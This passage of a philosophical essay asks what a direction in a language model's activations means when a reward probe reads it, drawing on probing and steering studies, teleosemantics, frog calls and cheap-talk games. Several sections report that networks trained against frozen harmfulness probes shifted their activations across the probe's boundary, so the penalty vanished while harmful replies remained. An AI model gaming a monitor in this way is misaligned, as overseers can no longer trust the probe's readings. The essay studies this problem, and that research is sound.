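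Someone who holds that later layers fix the meaning can accept this and say that a device counts as a consumer when the system performs its task through it. A readout that only supplies rewards doesn't count, because the finished network answers without it. A probe that keeps running after training might count. The probes that flagged doubtful claims for Gemma to reconsider would count as consumers within the larger system of model and probes, because they helped determine what that system wrote.

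*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also adopts a version of the use requirement for beliefs, alongside requirements of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Baker and colleagues distinguish several senses of representation and don't rank actual use above the others, because each suits a different research purpose. An engineer who wants to know how much an activation reveals about its input can call it a representation without asking what the model then does with it. But actual use matters for consumer-based semantics, because that approach is about errors and successes in behaviour.

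### Whether the later layers use what the probe reads

The main difficulty for this view is that the later layers may not use the direction that the readout reads. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for such use in Pythia, a family of open language models with released copies from many points in training. Xun gave four kinds of task to each of 48 networks, which covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000.

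For each task, Xun fitted a linear probe to the activations at one site in the network, then steered the network by adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction. Xun measured the change in the network's answer score, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer, and compared it with the change from adding vectors of the same length in random directions.

The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size and at least 0.982 on a separate set of test items. But in 43 of the 48 networks, steering along the same directions had an effect indistinguishable from that of random pushes. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering lowered the score of the correct answer. It raised the score in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

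The networks got better at the tasks. In the largest model, the answer score's AUROC rose from 0.524, barely better than chance, to 0.909 by the end of training. Its later layers must have been getting the relevant information, but apparently not from the direction the probe had found. The typical distance of activations along that direction still grew 57-fold, from 0.038 to 2.16, so the property became far more prominent along a direction that the later layers seemed not to use.

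Several limits make this weaker evidence than the count of 43 suggests. Xun steered at a single site and only by adding a vector, so the experiment could have missed a property that later layers read from several sites at once. The pushes were probably not too small, since larger ones also had no effect. But pushing along a probe's direction changed the average answer score by at most 0.016 in any network. In the two largest models, a typical random push changed it by 0.029 and 0.033, so even an effect as large as the biggest one in the study would have been lost in the noise. The tasks were also narrow, and a replication on OLMo-2, another family of open models, covered only two sizes. It found a fainter version of the same pattern, and Xun rates it as weak under a rule set before the experiment.

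High readability so early in training may also be weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models written descriptions of technical drawings. One set of probes, which judged whether a drawing had too few constraints, too many, or just enough to fix its shape, had macro-F1 scores between 0.718 and 0.739. Probes still scored between 0.676 and 0.690 on networks of the same design with random weights, so much of this information was readable without training the network. If functions come from training, a state that training never shaped has no function, and on Papineau's or Millikan's account it has no content, however well a probe reads it.

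Training made more difference when the probes had to identify the relation between two parts of a drawing, such as parallel or tangent. With eight possible labels, the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725. When Liang and colleagues had the same networks label the same pairs themselves, the networks scored between 0.028 and 0.344. The networks saw no examples of the task first, so the unfamiliar way of asking may account for some of the gap. Three of the models improved substantially after fine-tuning on only 400 labelled pairs. A network may therefore learn to use information it already carried. Fine-tuning changed both early and late layers, however, so it is unclear whether the later layers began to read the probe's direction or a new one.

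### Better directions for steering

Other experiments suggest a milder mismatch, in which later layers respond to the probe's direction but more strongly to a different one. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the sum of a harm signal, which is +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, and a disturbance of +3 or −3 unrelated to harm. The second is the disturbance alone.

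| Text | Disturbance | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Harmless | +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Harmless | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

On the first number alone, a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting the second number cancels the disturbance and separates the texts perfectly. A probe will therefore learn the direction (1, −1), scaled to length 1. But harmful and harmless texts differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0).

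Suppose the later layers use only the first number. A push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that number by 1, while an equal push along the probe's direction changes it by 0.71 and also changes the second number. If the later layers instead did the same subtraction as the probe, the probe's direction would steer better, changing their result by 1.41, compared with 1 for the mean difference. Comparing how well the two directions steer can therefore show whether the later layers combine the numbers as the probe does.

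Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a whole range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference between two classes of text, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects for variation within classes, much as the subtraction does in the example, but a very large $\lambda$ removes the correction and leaves only the mean difference. A stronger push usually has more effect, so Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the network's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

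The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the network towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), it steered about as well. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from the formula, so ordinary trained probes may behave somewhat differently. Their results still fit the later-layer view better than Xun's do, because the later layers did respond to the directions that the probes read.

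Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some directions have more effect than others. Suppose researchers add a small vector $v$ to an activation and want to know how much more likely the network becomes to write words that express some concept. Let $p$ be the network's probabilities for the next token, let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, and let $Jv$ be the resulting change in each token's logit. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then roughly

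$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and the correlation, with each token weighted by its probability.

Shafran and Geva call $\sigma_p(Jv)$ capacity. It is near zero if the later layers don't carry the push through to the logits, or if the push raises every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends on how likely the concept already is in that context. If its tokens have total probability $q$, then $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is one half and about 0.1 when $q$ is 1%. Alignment, the correlation, is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens. When it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely, which is one way steering can backfire.

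Across four models and 50 concepts, the later layers were highly sensitive to only a few directions at a time. The median effective number of these directions ranged from 23 to 47 across models, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Ordinary probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 26% more than ordinary probes. Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes, which can use only the directions with the greatest downstream effect. These probes had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model.

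A probe can ignore most of the available directions and lose little accuracy. So if designers want the reward to follow the directions that the later layers use, they can restrict the reward readout to those directions before training starts. Training may change which directions the later layers use.

The same study raises a harder problem for the view, because the push that best promoted a concept in one context usually pointed in a very different direction from the best push in another. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own direction. A reward readout measures the same direction on every text, but the later layers may use that direction on only some texts.

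Harding's criteria allow for this because they apply to one task at a time. A direction could represent harm when a network decides whether to refuse a request and represent nothing when it translates a recipe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. Landau and Keren, by contrast, question whether it makes sense to assess content apart from any task. Papineau's account suggests a compromise. The eagle call gets its content from the occasions when an eagle is there, however rare they are. Likewise, a direction that guides only refusals could get its content from them and still have that content when the network translates a recipe. This holds only if training preserved the direction because of its use in refusals, which steering alone cannot establish.

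### Directions that the later layers ignore

Defenders of this view hold that a direction the later layers never use has no content, because content requires a consumer inside the network. The direction still carries information, as smoke does about fire, and a readout can exploit that information, but the network represents nothing by it. On this view, the readout's use does not confer content either, so there are no competing meanings to reconcile.

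Defenders of the later layers can argue that a readout doesn't give a direction its meaning, even when nothing else uses that direction. A classifier that reads motion from the primary visual cortex may also be the only thing that uses the particular weighted sum it has found, but Ritchie and colleagues would not conclude that the sum represents motion in the brain.

This reply makes the view hard to refute, but it implies that many directions researchers name after harm or falsehood might have no meaning at all, and that a network could change greatly along them without representing anything new. It is also hard to show that later layers never use a direction, because a steering experiment covers a limited set of texts and usually tests for an immediate change in the output. Baker and colleagues point out that one part of a system can use a state without any visible effect on behaviour,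 for instance by holding it in working memory. A later token in a language model might use an earlier activation in a similar way. Xun's null results are some evidence that the probes' directions have no content, but they would be much stronger evidence if other kinds of intervention had also failed.

Partial overlap, as in Sadeghi and Becker's results on truthfulness, is probably more common. The view then assigns the content to the direction that the later layers use and treats the readout as a slightly misaligned measurement of it. The readout can still be more accurate about the text. In the example with two numbers, a harmless text with a disturbance of +3 has a first number of 2. Later layers that respond to positive values as harmful will treat this text as harmful, while the readout, which subtracts the disturbance, scores it correctly. On this view, the network has misrepresented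 the text. In the painter's case, the readout was wrong and the state was correct. Accuracy about the world therefore does not decide which reader fixes the meaning.

### The verdict on the shifted state

In the shifted-state example, harmful text ends up at −1 and harmless text at −3, and the later layers add 2 back. If the later layers fix the meaning, −1 now means "harmful" and the frozen readout is out of date.

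A researcher could confirm this by steering, without using the readout. Suppose they push a harmless text's activation from −3 to −1. The frozen readout gives both positions a penalty of zero. The later layers add 2 and now get +1 instead of −1, so the network starts to respond as it does to harmful text.

On this view, the answer is different if the shift comes before the correction. For a while, harmful text lies at −1 but the later layers still treat −1 as harmless, so the network misrepresents harmful text. The later layers are using the state in the old way, although the condition for that use to succeed no longer holds. The meaning changes once the later layers add the 2 back and training preserves that correction because it keeps the outputs right. The network then represents harmful text as harmful again.

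## The case that the reward readout fixes the meaning

In the shifted-state example, the later layers' correction changes what −1 means only because training preserves that correction. So even the view that later layers fix the meaning depends on the history of training. During reward training, the readout's scores help determine which settings the network keeps. If a state gets its function from whatever explains why it persists, then after reward training the readout is part of what gives the state its function.

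### Function as a reason for persisting

Garson uses zebra stripes to show how a trait's effect can help explain why the trait exists. According to the leading hypothesis, biting flies are reluctant to land on stripes, so striped zebras left more offspring. On that account, deterring flies is the function of stripes. The traditional version of this theory of function covers only things that reproduce, but Garson defines a trait's function as whatever it did that made it spread or last better than its rivals in a population. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of how they are connected, and Garson thinks this can give them functions.

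His example from learning is closer to reward training. An infant finds that a piercing cry attracts its father's attention more reliably than a softer one, so it gets into the habit of crying piercingly. The habit's function is to attract the father. The father both hears the cry and reinforces it by responding. A reward readout seems to combine the same two roles, since it reads an activation and its score reinforces whatever produced that activation.

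However, lasting longer than something else is not enough for a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but biologists would not say that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way. Critics replied with the example of rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. Garson accepts that this version of the objection requires a substantial revision of his theory.

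Garson's examples are neurons, habits and institutions, and his theory fits some parts of language model training better than others. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt sum to 1, so making one reply likelier makes others less likely. Tendencies to give different replies therefore compete, much as the infant's cries do, and the output term of the gradient strengthens some at the expense of others. The activation term involves no such competition. It changes the weights in the way calculated to improve the score, without trying several activations and keeping the best. So the theory applies most clearly to replies, but the readout influences the direction most directly through the activation term, where it is harder to find anything like selection.

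### Functions for designed things

Millikan's theory offers a way around this problem. As Jacob explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (2015), she distinguishes direct functions from derived ones. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the direct function of hiding the animal from predators, because that effect explains why chameleons still have the mechanism. When a chameleon sits on a particular branch, the mechanism also has the derived function of matching that branch's colour, even if no chameleon has matched that exact colour before.

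The philosopher Brandon Conley, whom Garson discusses, applies the distinction to the brain. A connection between neurons doesn't reproduce, but the mechanism that prunes connections has a direct function, and a surviving connection can derive its function from that mechanism. A training algorithm could play the same role as the pruning mechanism. Researchers keep copying and reusing such algorithms because the algorithms produce networks that do well on a chosen reward. A setting that the algorithm produces would then have the derived function of contributing to that reward, whether or not it ever competed with other settings.

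Tools can also get functions from their users. In Jacob's example, screwdrivers are for turning screws, but a particular screwdriver may be for driving this screw into this piece of wood, because somebody intends to use it that way. Similarly, linear classifiers are for separating classes, but a particular readout is for finding harmful text, because its designers fitted it to do so.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, trained to match the scores that human assessors had given loan applicants in millions of old cases. Lucie, a rejected applicant, asks what makes her score of 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank answers that the training does, since the same program trained on different data could have ended up assessing people's political affiliation. When Lucie asks about a number in the middle of the network,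 the bank says that this number means nothing by itself.

Training may explain in the same way why a readout's score means "harmful". But the score is the readout's output and the direction is its input, so that explanation alone doesn't establish that the direction also means "harmful".

Appealing to designers also risks circularity. Garson points out that a theory that explains representation through functions is circular if those functions depend on mental states with content. The problem is less serious here, because the designers' thoughts presumably have content for other reasons. The direction would then have a meaning, but only one derived from the designers' thoughts, like the meaning of the marks on a gauge.

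### Feedback that depends on the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks how the vectors in a network trained only on text could, in their own right, be about anything outside text. It answers that the vectors must carry information about the world, which they can do because people who live in the world wrote the text. They must also have a history of learning or selection that gives them a function concerning the world.

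Predicting the next token is not clearly such a function, because success at it depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better candidate in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a network's replies by norms such as truthfulness, and researchers train a reward model to predict the rankings, then train the network to score higher on that model. The reward then depends partly on the facts, so the network acquires the function of producing true statements. It can have that function even if it often fails to produce them.

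A reward readout can do the same. The labels for Prasad and colleagues' probes came from a model that checked claims by searching the web, so the standard was whether the claims held up. In the case of the little-known painter, suppose reward training teaches the network to withdraw a claim whenever the activation lies far along the direction, and this habit survives because the withdrawn claims are usually false. The direction used to mean "obscure subject", but the network now uses it to withdraw claims, which succeeds when the claim is false.

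This does influence meaning, but through the later layers, which do the withdrawing. In a post for the Brains Blog about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help a model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success. The content comes from what the state contributes to the answer. The reward only sets the standard the answer has to meet, and an ordinary reward model scores the text without reading the network's internal states. So the argument shows that feedback can change a direction's function inside the network, but not that the device giving the feedback is the consumer whose needs determine the content.

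Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are a source of mental content and argues that their replies are meaningful because they draw on an existing language. That would not make a hidden direction meaningful, because no community of speakers has a convention for using it.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, raised a different doubt by asking how a language model differs from a simple feedback controller, whose internal states engineers also tune until they guide successful behaviour. An engineer who tunes a thermostat judges whether it works, but its internal states are there to control the heating, not to inform the engineer.

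### The breeder's objection

Suppose a breeder of guard dogs always mates the loudest barkers. After some generations, the dogs bark more loudly because of the breeder's choices. But when a dog barks at night, the household gets up to look, which is worth doing only if a stranger is there. The breeder's choice succeeds whenever the bark is loud, whether or not a stranger is there. The breeder has shaped the bark, but its meaning depends on the household, so a selector need not be a consumer.

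The point doesn't depend on human purposes. If eagles catch more monkeys from groups that are slow to call, eagles help explain why vervets call promptly, but the calls are still not signals to eagles.

Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination work, also uses a breeding comparison in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It wants to use knowledge of a network's internals to control what the network learns from each piece of data, and it likens the advance over ordinary training to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Greater precision doesn't answer the objection, though, because a genetic engineer who edits a dog to bark more loudly doesn't need the information in the bark any more than a breeder does.

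But the comparison with breeding misrepresents the readout in one respect. The breeder cares about the bark itself, whereas a readout uses the activation as evidence about something else, such as whether a claim is false. Readouts are worth building because this evidence can replace graders that would have to check the claim. A better comparison is a breeder who takes growling as a sign that a dog bites, and stops breeding from dogs that growl. The growl gives this breeder information, and the method works only if dogs that growl really do bite. But because the breeder reads the growl correctly and acts on it, growling is bred out, and after a few generations the kennel may be full of dogs that bite without growling.

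### What would make the readout a consumer

The infant's father is a consumer as well as a selector. His own job is to look after the child. His response depends on the cry's accuracy, because offering food helps only if the child is hungry. Father and child also adjust to each other, and both do better when the cry is accurate. This last condition comes from Millikan's theory, in which, as Jacob describes it, producer and consumer have evolved together so that each can normally do its job only if the other does.

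The four training arrangements do well on the first two of these conditions and poorly on mutual adjustment.

| Arrangement | Job of its own | Success depends on an accurate state | Mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss passed back through a frozen readout | Yes | Yes | No; only the network adjusts |
| Loss passed back through a refitted readout | Yes, renewed at each refit | Yes | Both adjust, but towards different ends |
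| Score used only as a number | Yes | Yes | Weak; training mainly changes which replies the network writes |
| Score taken on a frozen copy | Yes | Yes, but the state is the copy's | No |

Every readout has a function, because researchers fitted it to agree with labels. Its score is correct only if the activation's position fits the text. Papineau allows consumers whose function is to produce further representations, so on his view producing a score can count as a response. The defender can also treat the readout and the training algorithm as one device that responds by changing the network's weights. The change does what the device's designers want only if the reading was accurate. This seems to be the best reply to the breeder's objection, and the remaining problem is mutual adjustment.

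When the readout is frozen, only the network can adjust. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, training moved the models' activations across the frozen readouts' boundaries, and the penalty fell to zero. The models still gave harmful replies, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Refitting comes closer to a partnership. In the same study, every refit of the harmfulness readout used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, so the readout has a continuing job of being accurate. But the network gains nothing when the readout scores a harmful reply correctly. A lower score means a smaller penalty, whether or not the score is right. Predators and prey adjust to each other in this way too, and Millikan requires that producer and consumer cooperate. (The philosopher Ulrich Stegmann has defended a theory in which the consumer alone is enough.)

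If training uses the score only as a number, the readout is more like an examiner, because its scores determine which replies become more common. If the readout reads a frozen copy of the network, it still scores the trained network's replies, but it could be a consumer only of the copy's states.

A different kind of training would satisfy all three conditions. In Harding's example, the classifier and BERT learned together to judge grammar, and a change in either that made the judgements more accurate benefited both. A network could be a cooperative producer for a harmfulness readout if training rewarded it for placing harmful text high along the direction and harmless text low. A penalty on high scores instead gives the network an incentive to place harmful text low whenever it writes some.

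### What the designer intends and what training rewards

A defender could accept that the readout is only a selector and still hold that it fixes the meaning by giving the direction a new function. But the designer's purpose and the actual reward imply different functions. The designer intends a position far along the direction to describe a text as harmful (an inventory, in Millikan's terms). Training rewards the network for keeping the readout's value low, which is more like an instruction (a shopping list).

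If the network can lower the number only by writing less harmful text, the two effects occur together. When one occurs without the other, the relevant effect under Garson's theory is the one that explains why training kept the settings it did. In the experiments with frozen readouts, that must be the low number, because the harmful replies remained.

The defender can appeal to an earlier cause, since training rewarded low numbers only because researchers had first fitted the readout to harmful text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly about networks trained only on records of game moves. The immediate function of such a network is to predict the next token, but they suggest that it may also acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors.

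For a reward readout, the corresponding condition is that writing harmless text is the easiest way to keep the readout's value low. When the readout was frozen, moving the activations was evidently easier. Refitting the readout makes that kind of evasion less durable, so the direction is more likely to acquire the function the designers intended. Whether it has that function therefore depends on how training went, and the designers cannot guarantee it by choosing good labels.

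Even if keeping the number low really is a function, it may not give the direction any content. A heart has a function but represents nothing. A chameleon's colour is a closer parallel because its function depends on an observer. Chameleons change colour because of predators' eyesight, and the colour works when a predator looks straight at the animal and fails to notice it. The predator doesn't use the colour as a sign of anything. An activation that training has pushed past a frozen cut-off has the same kind of function. "Keep this number low" describes what the weights are trained to do, not what a position along the direction represents.

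If the reward does produce content, that content may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that networks may track features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as people do. With a frozen readout, reward depends on whether a text's activations fall on one side of a boundary that researchers drew earlier. As the network changes, the texts on that side can become a mixture of harmless and harmful ones that no ordinary word describes.

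### The history before the reward

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, before any reward training, so the weights that determine where a text falls along the direction may have formed without any influence from the reward readout. Goodfire assumes this when it compares later training to sculpting a block of marble that pretraining provides.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some evidence that later training changes a network's representation of text little. The study fitted probes on models from before and after their later training, and tested each probe on the other version. In all six model families, it compared activations on the text itself with activations at the position where the network forms its answer. On the text, probes carried over well, and the separation between two classes fell by an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. At the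 answer position, training had reorganised the activations, and probes carried over only partly. The study did not test training against a readout, which could change the representation more. But it suggests that pretraining mostly explains how a network represents the text it reads, while later training has more influence on the activations from which it answers.

A defender can reply that recent history counts for more, since Garson describes a function as what a trait was selected for recently. They can also reply that selection can explain why something stays the same. For example, one of the three forms of male ruff, a wading bird, looks like a female and makes up about 1% of males. Selection may keep that form at a low but steady frequency, and its features still have functions. Reward training could likewise preserve a direction by undoing any change that lowers the reward.

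But that would have to be shown in each case, because a setting may also survive when the reward never put any pressure on it, as a hard rock persists on a beach. Garson also accepts that a later function can exist alongside an earlier one that it opposes. His example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to make animals pursue food and sex but may acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead. So even a successful argument from recent history would show only that the readout had added a function. The readout alone would fix the meaning only if the function from pretraining had lapsed.

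### After the readout is gone

On a historical theory of function, disconnecting the readout after training doesn't remove any function the readout gave the direction. Garson holds that whether a trait has a function depends on its history, not on what it can do now. The stripes of zebras in a country without biting flies would still have the function of deterring flies, at least until selection had acted on the zebras for some time. The weights of a deployed network normally don't change, so no later selection displaces the functions it got from training.

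But the meaning that survives would do little to explain the deployed network. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a good theory of content for neural networks should help to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. Once the readout is gone, steering along the direction can affect the output only through the later layers, so knowing how the readout would have scored the new position doesn't help to predict the result. It may help to explain how activations came to lie where they do.

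Some readouts stay in use after training. Prasad and colleagues, for example, used their reward probes to choose among the trained network's repairs. A probe used this way helps users only when its reading is accurate, which makes it a much better candidate for a consumer. But it qualifies because of its current use, so a probe that had never supplied a reward would qualify equally well if it were used the same way.

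### Two verdicts on the shifted state

If the frozen readout fixes the meaning according to its designers' intentions, −1 still means "harmless" in the shifted-state example, even though harmful text now lies there. The network therefore misrepresents every harmful text it handles, and the later layers succeed only because they correct this error. This reading agrees with the designers' complaint that something has gone wrong. But it also implies that the network represents harmless text at −3 correctly, and that the same network, with the same replies but no readout, would have made no mistake.

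If what training rewards fixes the meaning, nothing has gone wrong. The network was trained to keep the number at or below −1, and it has done so for both kinds of text. By the same standard, a breeder who selects against growling has succeeded if the dogs stop growling, even if they still bite.

Refitting the readout moves its cut-off to −2. Then −1 means "harmful" for the readout as well as for the later layers, and the intended content is correct again. The readout gives this result only because it was refitted to the network's shifted activations, so in this case the change in the network determines how the readout must read the direction.

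## The case that the direction has a separate meaning for each reader

If content is a relation between a state and its user, the same state can have different contents for different users, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. In the painter's case, the position along the direction could mean "obscure subject" for the later layers and "false claim" for the readout without contradiction. Both previous answers rule this out by assuming that a position has only one meaning.

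The standard definition of content assumes a single consumer, but it adapts easily to this view because it gives an answer for either reader. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* defines a state's content as the condition that the least detailed explanation of its consumer's past successes has to mention. For example, a complete explanation of how hearts circulate blood would mention that gravity stayed constant, but the least detailed one would not. When the readout has rightly penalised a sentence, the least detailed explanation is that the sentence was false. A fuller one would add that the network makes most of its mistakes about obscure people. When the later layers have rightly hedged, the least detailed explanation is that the subject was obscure.

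States with several readers are also common in nature. Artiga points out in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* that many potential senders in the brain connect to a large number of receivers. A theory of content that allowed only one reader per state would apply to very little of the brain.

### One call and two listeners

Male túngara frogs in Panama call from shallow pools at night. Each call begins with a whine that falls in pitch, and the male may add up to seven short bursts called chucks. According to *Do frog-eating bats perceptually bind the complex components of frog calls?*, the whine alone attracts females, and chucks after it make the call more attractive. *Cadences of the collective* reports a fivefold difference.

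The fringe-lipped bat hunts by listening to the same calls. bio.acousti.ca's reference page on the species, *Trachops cirrhosus*, summarises the early experiments. In 1981 Tuttle and Ryan reported that the bats could tell from the call alone whether a frog was edible or poisonous, and whether it was small enough to catch. The bats also preferred louder and faster calls. In 1982 Ryan, Tuttle and Rand found that bats, like female frogs, strongly preferred calls with chucks. The biologist Rachel Page told Smithsonian Magazine that chucks make a calling frog easier for bats to locate.

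A female that responds to the call needs to find a fertile male of her own species, whereas a bat needs to find prey that is edible and small enough to catch. Suppose a sterile male gives a normal call. A female that chooses him will have no young, but a bat that catches him still gets a full meal. If each listener's needs determine what the call means to it, the call is false for the female and true for the bat.

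Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness*, tested both listeners with the same kinds of recording. Each of 32 females and five bats chose between two loudspeakers. One played an average call, and the other played calls that varied in rate and number of chucks, along with ripples like those a male makes when he swats at biting midges. When the call rate rose by one standard deviation, the odds of choosing that speaker rose 2.6-fold for females and 1.4-fold for bats. More swatting lowered the odds for females by about a fifth, though the range of plausible values just included no effect. Swatting had no detectable effect on the bats' choices.

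So the listeners respond to some of the same features but not all of them. The evidence on chucks is less clear. In an earlier study that Leavell and colleagues cite, the proportion of chucks explained 84% of the variation in females' preferences and 74% in bats', but the new experiment found no effect of chucks alone on either. Bats also differ from females in that they approach chucks played without a whine, although males never make chucks that way.

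The bat resembles a reward readout more closely than the dog breeder or the eagles do. They shaped a signal without needing its information, whereas the bat needs that information and shapes the signal too, because catching the most conspicuous callers leaves quieter males to breed. The bat thus selects against conspicuous calls, much as a penalty selects against whatever the readout detects.

However, the frog does not call in order to help bats. Artiga's account requires the producer to have the function of helping the consumer, so the call represents nothing to the bat, however useful it is. By contrast, Artiga reports that the philosopher Rosa Cao holds that content depends only on an adequate receiver. The frog experiments show that one signal can serve two users with different conditions for success, but they cannot settle whether both conditions count as content.

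Someone could also say that the call has one content, "túngara frog here", which the listeners use for different purposes. It is harder to find a single content in the painter example, where the later layers have to detect an obscure subject and the readout has to detect a false claim. "False claim about an obscure subject" suits neither, because the later layers should hedge about obscure people even when the claim is true, and the readout should also catch false claims about famous people.

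### Honesty in front of two audiences

Economists have studied how a second listener affects what a speaker can credibly say. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analyse claims that have no direct effect on payoffs and that nobody can verify. The speaker knows which of two states the world is in, and each of two listeners wants to choose the action that suits that state. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's action.

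Suppose a firm knows whether its market is good or bad. If others believe the market is good, investors will lend the firm more and a rival will enter the market. The table gives the firm's gain from telling the truth rather than lying, if its listeners believe it. The numbers are invented.

| Audience | Market is good | Market is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | +3 | +1 |
| Rival alone, minor threat | −2 | +2 |
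| Investors and this rival together | +1 | +3 |
| Rival alone, major threat | −5 | +5 |
| Investors and this rival together | −2 | +6 |

A receiver can believe the firm only if the firm does at least as well by being honest as by lying in both states. Investors can believe it in private because it gains from being honest with them in either state. A rival can't, because the firm would call the market bad whatever the truth was. If the firm speaks in public and the rival is a minor threat, its total gains from honesty are +1 and +3, so both audiences can believe it. The investors' presence makes the firm honest towards the rival, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline.

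If the rival is a major threat, honesty in a good market costs the firm 2 overall. The firm would therefore lie, and the investors know this, so they ignore the announcement. Communication that worked in private fails when the rival is also listening, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

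Two audiences can also make a sender honest when neither could do so alone. A firm always wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. If it is strong, honesty might gain it 3 with the rating agency and lose it 1 with the union. If it is weak, honesty might lose it 1 with the agency and gain it 3 with the union. If it spoke to each privately, it would exaggerate its strength to the agency and its weakness to the union. If it speaks to both publicly, honesty gains it a net 2 whether it is strong or weak.

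In this model, a sender who can be honest with each receiver in private can always be honest with both in public, since adding two gains cannot produce a loss. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that this rule fails when the sender has three possible types, because private talk can then be credible when no public talk is. Laboratory experiments in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* broadly support the theory. People passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest talk, and adding an audience changed what the sender told the original one.

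### What carries over to a network

A network layer cannot be honest or lie, because it does not know whether a text is harmful and then decide whether to admit it. But adding gains together still applies to networks. Artiga notes that in evolutionary versions of such games, a payoff belongs to a strategy rather than a player and determines how likely the strategy is to recur. Something similar holds for a network's weights when training adds a readout's penalty to a loss on the network's output.

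A change of weights could make the direction less informative about harm. It might raise the output loss by 0.3, because the later layers were using that information, and lower the penalty by 0.5. The total loss would then fall by 0.2, so training would favour the change, and the readout would have degraded a signal that the later layers used. If the change lowered the penalty by only 0.1, training would oppose it, and the later layers' reliance on the direction would keep it readable.

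Other parts of Farrell and Gibbons's model do not apply here. Their receivers understand the sender's incentives and ignore claims that those incentives make worthless. A frozen readout keeps scoring activations the same way, however much training has changed what they correlate with. Refitting the readout corrects for this, but only after the change has happened.

The penalty also depends directly on the activation, whereas in cheap talk the message affects the sender only through what the receivers come to believe. Farrell and Gibbons exclude a similar case from their model. A firm's choice of accounting method can raise its reported profits, which pleases investors but also raises its tax bill. The case is excluded because the tax depends on the reported figure itself, whatever the tax office believes about the firm. A reward readout resembles the tax office in this respect, so training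 can reduce the penalty by changing the activation and leaving everything else alone.

The network also has an option that the firm lacks. In the shifted-state example, the later layers corrected for the shift, so the penalty disappeared without making the output worse. This is as if the firm had privately agreed a code with the investors before making its public announcement. In the model, however, a credible public message gives both receivers the same information, and only their actions differ. The model therefore shows how a second reader can change what a signal carries, but it does not directly support the claim that one signal has two contents. The shifted state supports that claim better, because the same position indicates opposite things to the two readers.

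### Does every decoder create a meaning?

The obvious objection is that this view assigns meaning too easily. Anyone with access to a network's activations can fit a probe to them. If being read were enough to give a direction meaning, it would gain a meaning whenever someone fitted a new probe, including the ones that found information about technical drawings in networks with random weights.

The network itself also contains many readers. In a network of 40 layers, an activation at layer 20 affects 20 later layers, each with its own attention mechanism and small network. If each of these uses the direction differently, it may have dozens of meanings before anyone attaches a readout.

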